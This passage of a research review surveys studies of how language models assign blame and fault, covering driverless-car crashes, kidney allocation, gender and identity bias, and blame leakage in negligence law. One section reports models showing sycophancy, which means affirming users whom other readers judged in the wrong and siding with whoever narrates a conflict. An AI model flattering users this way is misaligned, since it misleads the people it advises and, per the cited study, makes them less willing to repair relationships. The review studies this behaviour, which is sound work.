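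A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Yu and colleagues also changed the internal states. They took each probe's weights, removed the overlap with the other four probes, and added a small amount of the resulting direction v to the state:

new state = z + αv, or z − αv to push the other way,

where α sets the size of the push. If obligation matters as the theory predicts, pushing toward "obligation present" should turn a "low" into a "medium" or "high", and pushing away should lower the verdict. To pass, the push had to shift more than half the verdicts in the predicted direction, and had to do so compared with no push, a random push, and a push derived from shuffled labels.

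The effect was strongest 60% of the way through the network's layers, where 33 of 50 combinations of model, dimension and question type passed. Intention and obligation passed in all five models, for both responsibility and blame questions. Controllability passed least often.

This is good evidence that these models represent something like obligation and that this representation can change their verdicts, but it doesn't show that they reason as people do. The main experiment altered the state immediately before the answer, and the same kind of change at the end of the prompt had less consistent effects. If people with a duty also tend to receive more blame in the stories, the direction for obligation could partly represent "blame this person more". Removing its overlap with the other probes reduces this problem but can't rule it out.

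The smallest Llama model passed the tests for intention and obligation but matched the experts on only about 14% of responsibility questions, so passing these tests is weak evidence of good judgment.

### What a party could have done

Controllability concerns what someone could have done, and an earlier study suggests that models handle this differently from people. *Actual or counterfactual?* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) adapted an experiment in which two contestants try to lift a box together. Each contestant's force is their strength (the most force they can produce) multiplied by their effort (the percentage of that strength they use). The lift succeeds if their combined force is at least the weight of the box.

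Suppose the box weighs 6. One contestant has a strength of 2 and tries as hard as possible, producing a force of 2. The other has a strength of 10 but makes only a 30% effort, producing a force of 3. Together they fail to lift the box. Someone who judges by force will blame the weaker contestant more, who contributed less, while someone who judges by effort will blame the stronger one, who could have lifted the box alone.

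Xiang and colleagues gave ten language models the numbers for each pair and asked how much blame or credit each contestant deserved, from 0 to 10. They compared the answers with seven simple formulas. Human judgments were best explained by a formula combining how hard contestants tried with how much harder they could have tried, while most models' judgments were best explained by force alone. The models differed from people mainly when the lift failed. All ten gave credit for successes much as people did. Larger models came closer to human judgments of failure, but force still best explained the judgments of most of them.

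The models date mostly from 2024, so newer ones may do better. If newer models still equate blame with a small contribution, they could be unfair to anyone whose job is to stand by. A driver supervising an automated car, for example, contributes little by design until something goes wrong. A model might then blame the driver for doing little, without accounting for how much they could have done in the time available.

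### When blame has consequences

A model can also match people's judgments of responsibility but differ on what should follow from them. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, asked 12 models about two patients who need the same kidney. Patient A has no history of unhealthy behavior, while patient B has drunk heavily, smoked, used drugs or eaten badly. The researchers tested seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning, and compared all the answers with those of people in an earlier study.

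Models and people gave almost the same average rating for how responsible patient B was for the behavior, 4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale. In a related set of vignettes about who should get the kidney, 67.6% of people chose patient A, but models did so in only 24.7% of answers without extended reasoning and 9.4% with it. Most of the other answers were to decide at random. Models rated the statement that deciding by patient B's behavior would be unfair at an average of 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for people.

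The models' written reasoning suggests that this was deliberate. Most answers that rated patient B highly responsible but still chose at random mentioned the responsibility and then set it aside, citing fairness or equal treatment. Many medical ethicists would agree with that reasoning, so the gap is not necessarily a mistake.

Testing a model on one question and relying on its answer to another can hide problems. Suppose an insurer asks a model to rate a driver's blame from 0 to 100, and a formula turns the rating into a share of a $100,000 loss. The formula triggers a payment even if the model would have been less likely to recommend one when asked directly. Now suppose the insurer finds that the model's blame ratings match human ones, then asks the model how to divide the $100,000. The model might suggest something closer to an equal split, which the check on blame ratings would not have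 revealed. The insurer therefore needs to test the answer that determines the payment.

The gap may well be smaller for compensation, which the study did not cover, because withholding a kidney can kill someone, while negligence law expects the party at fault to pay. But wording made a difference even within the study. Models readily called patient B responsible for the behavior, yet they were much less willing than people to say that patient B was "at fault" for not getting the kidney. The result is relevant to insurers because they use the word "fault," though the two questions were about different things and used different scales.

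What patient B could have known also affected models' answers more than people's. Without extended reasoning, models gave the kidney to patient A in 37.4% of answers when patient B knew the risks, and in 12.6% when patient B had no easy way to find out. People's judgments barely changed. Hosseini and colleagues also tried versions in which a person or an AI agent had wrongly told patient B that the behavior was safe. The models' answers were almost the same whichever one gave the advice. This is a rare comparison between a human and an AI in the same role, but it measures how far the advice excuses the patient, not how much the adviser is to blame.

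### Siding with the narrator

The artillery story has a neutral narrator, but real disputes are often described to a model by someone involved. Language models tend to agree with users or flatter them too much, a tendency called sycophancy. *ELEPHANT* (2025) introduced the broader notion of social sycophancy, in which a model's answers protect a user's self-image too much, by affirming the user or avoiding criticism.

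It is hard to tell sycophancy from a correct verdict when the user may be in the right. One solution is to give the model the same story from both sides. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether they were wrong to get mad at their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner. The model clears them, but it also clears the mother when she tells the story. On AITA, "not the asshole" means that the other person is in the wrong, and a separate verdict covers conflicts where nobody is at fault. Giving both sides "not the asshole" is therefore inconsistent, whoever was right.

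*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) used Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and reports that models often affirmed the poster anyway. In a further experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI model, and affirmation made them less inclined to repair the relationship. A driver who talks through a crash with a flattering chatbot could plausibly become less willing to settle.

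A model can respond kindly and still judge that someone did wrong. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) compares models' answers to first-person and third-person versions of the same post, and counts two answers as equivalent if both conclude that the act was wrong, even if only one opens with sympathy. Studies that count any warm reply as taking sides will exaggerate how often models do so.

In the largest of these tests, telling the same conflict from a different narrative perspective changed who the models blamed, but not always to the narrator's advantage. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes 11 kinds of edits to 2,939 everyday conflicts, which produced about 129,000 judgments from four models. Verdicts that nobody was at fault were the least stable, with 30.2% of them flipping. In one conflict, the verdict flipped 26 times, and 24 of those flips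 changed the narrator from cleared to at fault.

Emotional text unrelated to the conflict can also affect the verdict. According to *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), adding irrelevant negative text to AITA posts changed the probability that GPT-4.1 would clear the narrator by an average of 11.9 percentage points in either direction, while neutral text changed it by only 2.6 points. For Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, the figures were 28.2 and 21.9, so even neutral text had a large effect. *SyPS* (2026) reports that models also respond to signs of confidence, distress or a wish for validation in the user's wording, so tests with neutral wording may underestimate sycophancy.

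After a crash involving an automated car, the human driver can give a statement, perhaps an upset one, while the driving system leaves only a log. A bias toward the narrator would lead a language model to assign the human less blame. This would offset the moral crumple zone effect, the tendency to blame the nearest person, so an experiment that gives the model a first-person statement from the human alone could hide that effect.

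### Who the parties are, and who is asking

Blame should not depend on a party's gender unless gender is relevant to the case. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) tests this on AITA posts by rewriting each conflict in four versions, so that the poster and the other party can each be a man or a woman. The models favored women when assigning blame. This design is the most relevant to judging fault because it involves both parties to the same dispute and changes only their genders.

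Related tasks give a better idea of how large such effects can be. Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026), in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, wrote 27 versions of each of 550 sentences, such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard", changing only the pronouns, names and gender labels. They asked nine models whether each sentence was fair. Grok 4, the most accurate, was 19.6% more likely to call a sentence fair when its subject was singular, third-person and non-binary. At the other extreme, it was 22.9% more likely to call a sentence unfair when it addressed a group of men as "you".

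Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, asked ten models whether it was acceptable to abuse or torture someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. On a seven-point scale, the models rated abusing a man as more acceptable than abusing a woman by an average of 2.13 points. For torture, the average gap was 0.78 points. The gap varied widely by model. For abuse, it was 5.06 points for GPT-5.5 and 0.27 for Claude Fable 5. Three models had no gap, but two of those rejected the violence every time and the third accepted it every time. The study measures whether harm to a victim is acceptable, not how much blame a wrongdoer deserves, and its scenario is unlike most liability claims. Its results still show that a finding for one model may not hold for another.

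Nationality, race and religion can also matter. Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, asked three open models whether people had succeeded or failed because of effort, ability, the difficulty of the task, or luck. The explanations varied with the person's identity, which the researchers indicated partly through names. The study concerned success and failure rather than harm, but a model that attributed one driver's crash to carelessness and another's to a slippery road would judge their fault differently.

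Even the identity of the person asking can change the answer. Fourie, Ray and Manicom held 12,000 short conversations with GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026). In each, the user mentioned their profession and talked about their work without expressing any moral view, then asked how wrong an act was, from 0 to 100. The conversations covered 20 professions, including judge, debt collector and insurance claims adjuster, and ten acts, such as killing, cheating and breaking the law.

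The user's profession had a statistically significant effect on both models' ratings of every act. Average ratings for breaking the law differed by up to 36.2 points between professions in GPT-4.1 mini and 21.7 in Gemini. Profession explained 11% to 73% of the variation in ratings, depending on the act and model. A high percentage doesn't always mean a large shift, because a model that gives nearly the same rating every time has little variation to explain. Gemini's ratings for killing, for example, averaged 99.5 whatever the user's profession.

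Fourie and colleagues did not test a prompt without a profession, so they can't tell which professions changed the model's answer. They also asked about acts in the abstract. "Breaking the law" could mean jaywalking or armed robbery, and a model may use the user's profession to guess which one the user means. The effect might be smaller with a claims file, which describes what happened in more detail. But if two insurers sent the same file to the same model, and one described its user as an adjuster and the other as a defense lawyer, the model might divide fault differently and neither insurer would know.

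## When the same crash is caused by a person or by a machine

*Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether language models blame machines more than people. In 2023, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, matching accident reports in which either a person or a machine was driving. GPT-4 usually judged the machine more harshly, while GPT-3.5 did so less consistently. Peng Liu, one of the researchers, had already run similar experiments on people.

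Nobody seems to have published a replication of the study by Chu and colleagues on models from 2025 or 2026. Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) tested 52 models on dilemmas about driverless cars, but asked whom the car should save, not who was to blame. The results of Chu and colleagues therefore cover only two old chatbots, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which did not have extended reasoning, and newer models may well differ. In the kidney study by Hosseini and colleagues, models without extended reasoning held patients less responsible for their disease than people did (3.66 against 3.94 on a five-point scale), while models with it came very close to people (3.91).

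### Three studies of two chatbots

The researchers typed their questions into the ChatGPT website and treated each new chat as a separate participant. Each chat covered one accident with one kind of driver.

Study 1 repeated an experiment that Liu had run with 325 people in China, so the prompts were in Chinese. A mock news report described a car crash that killed a pedestrian. A human driver and a driving system shared control of the car, and the report named one of them as the cause. The chatbot then rated, from 1 to 10, how negative it felt about the accident, how much the named party deserved blame, and how far that party had caused the death.

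On average, GPT-4 rated the driving system and its manufacturer higher than the human driver, both for blame (9.01 versus 8.30) and for causing the death (9.73 versus 9.32). The people in Liu's experiment showed the same tendency. GPT-3.5 showed no reliable difference on either question. It may have treated the two cases alike, but nearly a quarter of its answers, most often those about its feelings, were 5, the middle of the scale, which left less room for a difference to appear.

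Study 2 used four accidents caused by bad luck, taken from the experiments by Hidalgo and colleagues. In two, a pedestrian or a dog runs in front of the car, and in the other two, a tree falls. The prompts were in English, and the scales ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The questions covered harm, intention, moral rightness and responsibility, but not blame itself.

GPT-4 rated the driverless car's action as more harmful and less morally right than the human driver's, by 0.08 in each case, or just under one step on the scale. But it rated the car's action as less intentional, again by 0.08, and rated the car as less responsible in the two accidents with a falling tree. Hidalgo's American participants had rated the driverless car higher on both intention and responsibility. GPT-3.5 also rated the driverless car's action as more harmful, and it rated the car as less responsible in all four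 accidents.

The models' training data might have included these earlier experiments, so the researchers wrote a new story for Study 3. On a cold and windy day, a driver working for a supermarket chain swerves to avoid a vehicle that suddenly changes lanes, loses control, and kills a pedestrian on the sidewalk. In the other version, a fully automated vehicle does the same. The researchers gave the story to both models, in English, and to 259 people in China. People and both models blamed the machine more. GPT-4 rated the machine's blame at 6.72 and the human driver's at 3.80, while people rated them at 6.73 and 5.24.

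### How GPT-4's gap compares with people's

Chu and colleagues report the size of each difference as Cohen's d, a standardized effect:

d = (average for the machine − average for the human) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the answers spread around their average. In Study 3, d for blame was 3.05 for GPT-4 and 0.59 for people, which makes GPT-4 look about five times as biased. The raw gaps, in points on the ten-point scale, look quite different:

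| Study | Who judged | Blame for machine | Blame for human | Raw gap | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People | 7.92 | 7.42 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 1 | GPT-4 | 9.01 | 8.30 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 3 | People | 6.73 | 5.24 | 1.49 | 0.59 |
| 3 | GPT-4 | 6.72 | 3.80 | 2.92 | 3.05 |
| 3 | GPT-3.5 | 6.38 | 5.35 | 1.03 | 1.31 |

In Study 3, GPT-4's raw gap was about twice as large as people's, but its d was about five times as large. The rest of the difference arises because d divides the gap by the standard deviation, which was about 2.5 points for people and about 0.95 for GPT-4. People's answers varied more because people disagree with each other, whereas GPT-4's answers all came from the same model. Comparing d can therefore be misleading. GPT-3.5's d was more than twice people's, even though its raw gap was smaller.

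Other comparisons of models with people have the same problem. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), three agents built on a language model always answered that a driverless car should swerve to save more lives, while 21% to 26% of people preferred that it stay on course. The spread of a model's answers also depends on its temperature, a setting that controls how random they are. Lowering it would reduce the spread and raise d, even if the average gap stayed the same.

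Raw gaps are more useful than standardized ones to anyone who uses the scores, since an insurer that converts blame into money would convert points, not standard deviations. In Study 3, GPT-4's gap differed from people's by about 1.4 points, which is too large to be chance by a rough calculation from the published figures. In Study 1, the difference was only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

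The table also shows that the extra gap in Study 3 came from the scores for the human driver. GPT-4 and people gave the machine almost exactly the same score, but GPT-4 blamed the unlucky driver 1.44 points less than people did. In Study 1, where the driver had caused the crash, GPT-4 blamed the driver more than people did, so it was not lenient in general.

Language may account for part of the difference from people, because Study 3 compared the models' answers in English with answers from people in China. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) found that 13 models gave more lenient moral verdicts in Chinese than in English, by 1 to 11 percentage points. If the same shift applies to blame for crashes, GPT-4 might have given different scores in Chinese, but it is unclear whether the gap between human and machine would have changed.

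### What else changed along with the driver

In Studies 1 and 3, the questions about the human driver covered only the driver, but the questions about the machine covered "the automated driving system and its manufacturer". GPT-4's score of 6.72 therefore applies to the machine and the company together. A model could have given the same score by blaming only the manufacturer, for example for not testing the system better on windy days.

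In Study 2, the researchers asked about the driverless car without its manufacturer, and both models tended to hold it less responsible than the human driver. One reason they gave was that the car's developers and operators should share the responsibility. Chu and colleagues think this may explain why the results differ. That's a reasonable guess, but the researchers also used different accidents in Study 2 and asked about responsibility in general instead of responsibility for a death.

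Experiments on people show that mentioning a machine's makers can change how people judge it. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, asked 1,002 American adults about a runaway mine train with four miners aboard. Diverting it would save them but kill another miner. Of those who read about a repairman, 71.1% thought it permissible for him to divert the train, and the figure was the same for a repair robot. It fell to 61.8% when the story added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot. The study measured permissibility rather than blame, and Carro and Lagnado found that adding a careless developer hardly changed how much people blamed an AI for hacking. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat cases that mention a machine's manufacturer as interchangeable with cases that mention only the machine.

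The human driver in Study 3 worked for a supermarket chain, but the question left the chain out. *Victim Blaming Bias in Traffic Accidents Using Large Language Models* describes a test of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on 144 road safety scenarios. The models always held the driver responsible in private trips, but held the company responsible in 69.4% of work-related ones. If GPT-4 has a similar tendency, it may have given the supermarket's driver only 3.80 because it assigned some of the blame to the supermarket. The automated vehicle was also being used for the supermarket, but its score already included one company.

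A smaller difference was that the machine version of Study 3 also gave the models and participants a description of fully automated vehicles, while the human version had no equivalent. This description might have raised expectations of what the vehicle could do. Both models came from OpenAI and every story was about driving, so the study provides little evidence about other companies' models or about machines such as surgical robots.

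### Why the scores do not predict a split

The car in Study 1 had both a human driver and a driving system, but each news report named only one of them as the cause, and the chatbot rated only that one. The 9.01 and the 8.30 come from different chats about different crashes, so they don't show how the chatbot would judge a driver and a system that shared control.

Nothing in the study supports an insurer using these scores to apportion fault, because GPT-4 never had to choose between the driver and the machine. Dividing each score by their sum would give the machine and its manufacturer 52% of the fault and the driver 48%, but the same model might have given the driver 60% if both had failed to brake.

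People's answers change in this way. Participants in the experiments by Awad and colleagues blamed a machine less when it shared control with a human than when it drove alone. Their scores for the lone machine would therefore overestimate how much they blamed the machine in a shared crash. A missed intervention also raises the question of whether the driver had enough time to correct the system's mistake, which did not come up in Study 1.

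The study therefore does not test for the moral crumple zone in language models. GPT-4 could judge a machine harshly when judging it separately and still put most of the blame on a human supervisor when judging the two together.

### Whether harsher judgment of machines is a bias

Chu and colleagues call the pattern a bias but acknowledge that it could be justified. It might reflect reasonable doubt about a new technology, for example, or a higher standard for machines that lack human limitations.

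A good argument for the higher standard is that, as Chen and Xie point out, programmers can plan in advance, with resources and foresight that a person deciding under pressure lacks. The supermarket's driver had perhaps a second to react to the other vehicle, while the maker of the automated vehicle had years to prepare for sudden lane changes and could test its software on thousands of simulated ones. A flaw in that software could also affect every vehicle that runs it. Under the Path Model, in which blame depends partly on the capacity to prevent harm, the maker may deserve more blame for the same swerve.

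The law also treats products differently from people. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product, so its maker can be liable for a defect without having been careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026.

Under this rule, the manufacturer does not always pay. The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage, and the causal link between them, although courts presume a defect in some cases, such as an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. An older product is not defective just because a better one exists. If no vehicle could reasonably have avoided the pedestrian in Study 3, the manufacturer might owe nothing.

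Even when the manufacturer does owe money, product liability explains only the difference in who pays, and Chu and colleagues asked about blame. A fault-judging model that blames a manufacturer more because the manufacturer will probably have to pay confuses who pays with who is to blame.

The legal scholar Ryan Abbott thinks the law should treat people and machines more equally, and in *Reasonable Robots*, Abbott (2020) proposes judging harm caused by AI under negligence, the standard that applies to people. In the BRINK interview *Should AI be Treated the Same as Humans Legally?*, Abbott gives the example of a child who jumps in front of a car. A human driver is not liable if a reasonable driver could not have stopped. A driverless car is a commercial product, so its maker faces a stricter standard for the same accident, even if the car is safer overall than a human driver. Abbott worries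 that this makes safer technology more expensive and so discourages people from using it.

Abbott would hold machines and people to today's human standard only until machines are safer than people and practical to use. After that, Abbott would hold people to the machine's standard, so a human driver would be liable for any accident that a self-driving car would have avoided.

At least one company's driverless cars now seem to be much safer than human drivers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compared its crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, through June 2026, with those of human drivers in the same areas. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. The figures include crashes that were not Waymo's fault. They exclude human driving on freeways, and Waymo raised the human injury rate to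 allow for crashes that nobody reported to the police. Waymo acknowledges that no perfect comparison is possible.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, similarly found 81% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers over about 50 million earlier driverless miles in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). For all crashes serious enough that a person would typically report them, the reduction was 68%. It was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher.

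Both sides can use these numbers. If driverless cars prevent most injuries, blaming them more for each remaining crash could slow a technology that prevents harm. But a car that avoids so many crashes may also have been better able to avoid this one, which would be a reason to expect more from it. Neither argument settles who was at fault in a particular case, because an 82% lower crash rate does not show whether the car could have stopped for a particular pedestrian. A model judging fault should look for evidence about that. The numbers also come from cars with no human driver, so they do not apply to shared control, where, as IIHS notes, drivers can lose focus or trust the system too much.

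Higher standards cannot explain every harsh judgment, though. Rachlinski reports an experiment in which 967 trial judges assigned more liability to a self-driving vehicle than to a human-driven one for an accident in identical circumstances. The judges also rated identical injuries as more serious when a self-driving vehicle had caused them. Someone could defend the extra liability by arguing that engineers should do better than drivers, but the injury ratings are much harder to defend, because an injury is equally serious whether a person or a machine causes it.

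GPT-4's harm ratings in Study 2 have the same problem, and they are probably the best evidence in the study that GPT-4 was biased. They are not conclusive, because GPT-4 was asked how harmful the action was, not how bad the injury was, and it might have considered the risk from other cars with the same software. The blame ratings in Study 3 are more ambiguous. Some extra blame for the manufacturer might be fair, but the story didn't say how the vehicle was designed or tested, so GPT-4 could only have assumed that the manufacturer should have done more.

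### Where the gap might come from

The simplest explanation is that GPT-4 learned to judge machines harshly from human writing. The experiments by Liu and by Hidalgo were both public before Chu and colleagues began, so its training data might even have included their results. Memorization is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the story in Study 3 was new. But if GPT-4 had trained on thousands of wary articles about driverless cars, it could easily have applied the same wariness to a new crash.

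Chu and colleagues suspect that something other than copying may be involved, partly because the models did not match people on everything. Hidalgo argues that people judge machines more harshly because they see a machine's actions as more intentional. This can't explain GPT-4's judgments, since GPT-4 rated the driverless car's actions as less intentional. Liu argues that crashes caused by machines provoke stronger negative feelings. GPT-4 did report stronger negative feelings about the machine's crash in Study 3 (8.50 against 8.11), but the researchers doubt that it has feelings to report. The people in Study 3 felt equally negative about both crashes and still blamed the machine more, so feelings may not be the whole explanation even for people.

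In the box-lifting task used by Xiang and colleagues, most models judged failures by a different rule than people did, which is further evidence that models don't simply reproduce human judgments. A model may still have learned a rough version of human attitudes and applied it badly.

Another possible source is fine-tuning, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into a helpful chatbot. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* describes a study in which models gave more altruistic advice than people did, and rephrasing a question could reverse a model's recommendation. The researchers suggest the altruism may come from fine-tuning models to be helpful and avoid harm.

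Something similar could explain the odd mix of results in Study 2. In Study 1, one of the chatbots said it lacked "genuine emotions and subjective experiences". In Study 2, the models said much the same about driverless cars, which they explained "do not possess intentions or consciousness". Perhaps fine-tuning taught the models to deny having a mind, and they extended the denial to other machines, which would lower their ratings of the car's intention and responsibility. Fine-tuning for kindness could also have made GPT-4 more forgiving of the unlucky driver in Study 3. Nobody has tested either idea, but giving the same crashes to a model before and after fine-tuning would be a good start.

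The models' own explanations reveal little about why their scores differ. Chu and colleagues used a later model, GPT-4o, to summarize the reasons the chatbots gave, and found none of the usual explanations for people's harshness toward machines. When rating who caused the death in Study 3, GPT-4 cited the human driver's inability to handle the situation safely in one version and the automated system's failure to do so in the other. The scores differed by 1.44 points even though these reasons are nearly the same. A chatbot can also write a reason to fit a score it has already given.

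The manufacturer may explain the gap in blame better than any of these. GPT-4 gave higher blame scores when the question included a company, and in Study 2, without one, it never rated the driverless car reliably more responsible than the human. If the company accounts for most of the gap, little of it may be due to prejudice against machines.

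## How the list of parties and the answer scale move blame

Fault can be divided only among parties who can legally bear it, and American law excludes AI systems from that list. A juror who thinks the system deserves a quarter of the blame has to assign that quarter to someone else. Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when some of that share goes to the victim or the user instead of the company behind the system, and they measured it in a study of human mock jurors.

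### Taking the AI off the list

Each of the 199 American participants judged two of four invented cases, each involving a $100,000 loss. In one, a restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix a slow website, and the system makes room on the server by deleting a neighboring shop's records. In another, an editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, and strangers later get the system to reproduce long excerpts. The other two involve a fake kidnapping and a weight-loss plan.

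The experiment had three phases. In phase 1, participants answered yes-or-no questions about what each party had done, then divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that built and ran the AI system, and the system itself. In phase 2, the researchers told participants that the system could not legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In phase 3, participants learned how the law uses fault to decide who pays, then divided the fault once more while a calculator showed how much each party would pay.

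In phase 1, 36% of participants blamed the AI system at least once. In the two cases where the company's product had helped cause the harm, the system received some fault in 40% of answers about the leaked novel and 37% of those about the deleted records. In the two cases where the product had not contributed, the figures were 16% and 10%. One participant assigned the system 65% of the fault because it had "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first".

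Three participants who judged the leaked novel gave identical answers in phase 1 and then went different ways:

| | Victim | User | Company | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, phase 1 | 10 | 35 | 40 | 15 |
| One participant, phase 2 | 10 | 35 | 55 | – |
| Another, phase 2 | 12 | 41 | 47 | – |
| Another, phase 2 | 25 | 45 | 30 | – |

The participant who ended with 55% for the company gave it the AI system's whole share. The one who ended with 47% raised every remaining party's share by the same factor. The one who ended with 30% blamed the company less than before, even though its AI system was no longer on the list.

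Nguyen and colleagues measure leakage in two ways. Absolute leakage is the number of points that the victim and user gain between the phases. Proportional leakage counts only what they gain beyond rescaling, which would turn a party's original share s into

100 × s / (100 − a),

where a is the AI's original share. For the victim in the table, that is 100 × 10 / 85, or about 11.8. The participant who rescaled everyone therefore shows absolute leakage but no proportional leakage.

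The range is so wide because the two measures of leakage give very different rates. Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 71 (73%) showed absolute leakage, but only 26 of 95 (27%) showed proportional leakage. The second count excludes two answers that had given the AI all the fault, which left no other shares to rescale. Most people who leaked blame by the absolute measure had roughly kept the other parties' relative shares.

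The better measure depends on what an AI system resembles legally. An employer normally takes on an employee's share of the fault. In one Pennsylvania case, the jury gave an employee 19% and the employer 45%, and the court added the two together. If an AI system is like an employee, the company should take on the AI system's whole share, and 73% is the relevant figure. If it is more like a bankrupt defendant, American courts and statutes usually spread the missing share among the other parties in proportion to their own shares, and 27% is the better figure. The 27% figure is also harder to explain away, because those participants changed how the remaining parties compared with each other.

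Even so, some participants may have changed their answers because they reconsidered, not because of what they learned. Every participant learned that the AI could not bear fault, so there was no comparison group that answered the same question twice. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation because the researchers reminded participants of their earlier answers.

By the absolute measure, the blame went to the user alone in 31 answers, the victim alone in 23, and both in 17. Blaming the user fits the idea of the moral crumple zone. Blaming the victim goes beyond that idea, since a victim may never have used the system.

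### What the missing share costs

In another example with a $100,000 loss, someone assigns 10% of the fault to the victim, 20% to the user, 40% to the company and 30% to the AI system. The table applies comparative negligence. Its last column assumes that the user has no money and that proportionate liability applies, meaning each defendant owes only its own share.

| Who takes the AI's 30 points | Victim | User | Company | Victim recovers | Victim recovers if the user can't pay |
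|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 10% | 20% | 70% | $90,000 | $70,000 |
| Everyone, in proportion | 14.3% | 28.6% | 57.1% | about $85,700 | about $57,100 |
| The user | 10% | 50% | 40% | $90,000 | $40,000 |
| The victim | 40% | 20% | 40% | $60,000 | $40,000 |

When blame leaks to the user, the victim loses money only if the user can't pay. The victim then collects $30,000 less than if the AI's share had gone to the company. Nguyen and colleagues propose applying joint and several liability to careless companies and users in these cases, which would let the victim collect the full $90,000 from the company alone. This rule would not help when the blame leaks to the victim.

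If the 30 points stayed with the AI system, the user would owe $20,000, the company $40,000 and the system nothing. The victim would recover $60,000, the same as if those points had been assigned to the victim. A fault-judging model that lists the AI as a party therefore leaves someone else to decide who pays for the AI's share.

The victim can lose more in a state that bars recovery once the victim's fault reaches 50%. Suppose the damages are $100,000, and the victim starts with 30% of the fault and the AI with 25%. If the company takes the AI's share, the victim recovers $70,000. If the remaining parties split that share in proportion to their existing fault, the victim's fault rises to 40% and they recover $60,000. If the whole share shifts to the victim, their fault rises to 55% and they recover nothing. A shift of 20 points is enough to bar recovery, and the 20th point alone costs the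 victim $51,000, compared with $19,000 for the first 19 combined.

Rescaling can also push a victim over the bar. If the victim starts at 40% and the AI at 25%, removing the AI's share and rescaling the rest puts the victim at 53%, and they get nothing. The proportional measure does not count this as leakage, because the victim's blame relative to the user and the company has not changed.

Jurors could notice the threshold and adjust their answers to avoid it. In phase 3, two-thirds of participants learned a rule under which compensation or a defendant's liability jumps at some percentage. Only 10 of their 258 answers (3.9%) crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) among participants who had not learned such a rule. One juror lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before. Another raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, just enough to make it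 liable for everything the victim could recover, and justified the change with an assumption that was not in the case. None of those who explained a crossing mentioned the rule or the money. So if leakage pushed a victim's share over a threshold, most jurors would probably not adjust their answers to bring it back.

Nguyen and colleagues demonstrated blame leakage in people, but nobody appears to have published a test of it in language models. A model that knows the law on employers might move the AI's share to the company more reliably than jurors do, or it might show more leakage. A simple experiment would give a model the same case with and without the AI on the list, in separate chats, and compare the average shares. Repeating the case many times with the list unchanged would supply the comparison group that the human study lacked.

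### Separate ratings and shares of 100

The list of parties matters less when a model rates each party separately, as people did in Carro and Lagnado's hacking experiments. When percentages must sum to 100, any share given to an added party reduces the total left for the others.

For example, suppose a model rates a driver's blame at 80 out of 100 and a car maker's at 40. Converted to shares, that is 67% and 33%. If the file also names a software supplier, and the model rates it at 40 too, the driver's share drops to 50%. On a $100,000 loss, adding the supplier reduces the driver's part by about $17,000, although the driver's conduct and rating haven't changed. A model that has to give shares directly might not follow this arithmetic, and there seems to be no published study that collects both ratings and shares from the same model.

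One study, *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026), does show how a model uses a scale on which more credit or blame for one party means less for the other. It paired 800 agents built on Llama-3.3-70B and compared them with 764 people who had played the same game. Each player chooses one of nine locations, and locations with bigger rewards carry a higher risk of attack by a predator. The pair forages at the midpoint of the two choices and shares the result equally. Afterward, each player rates their own share of the credit or blame on a five-level scale from 0 (all the partner's) to 1 (all their own).

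The agents chose the exact middle of the scale in 74% of rounds. On average they used 2.2 of the five levels, while people used 4.0. Some of those middle answers were surely right, because two players who pick the same location are equally responsible. But the agents also stayed closer to the middle than people did when the two players' choices differed. After an attack, people who had made the safer choice accepted 30% of the blame on average, and those who had made the riskier choice accepted 62%. The agents accepted 43% and 57%, respectively.

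Staying near the middle may be reasonable. The agents' two averages add up to 100%, while people's add up to 92%, which suggests that people avoided some of the blame. The study involved only one model, which was judging its own results rather than a dispute between strangers, and no pair combined a person with a machine. But a fault-judging model with the same tendency would help whichever party was mostly at fault. Its 50/50 splits would also be hard to interpret, since the model might have judged the parties equally at fault or might have defaulted to the middle.

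The kidney study by Hosseini and colleagues also suggests that models favor neutral options. The models still preferred choosing the patient at random when that option was worded as "flip a coin" or "leave it to chance". Models could plausibly favor an equal split on a claims form in a similar way.

### The order of the options

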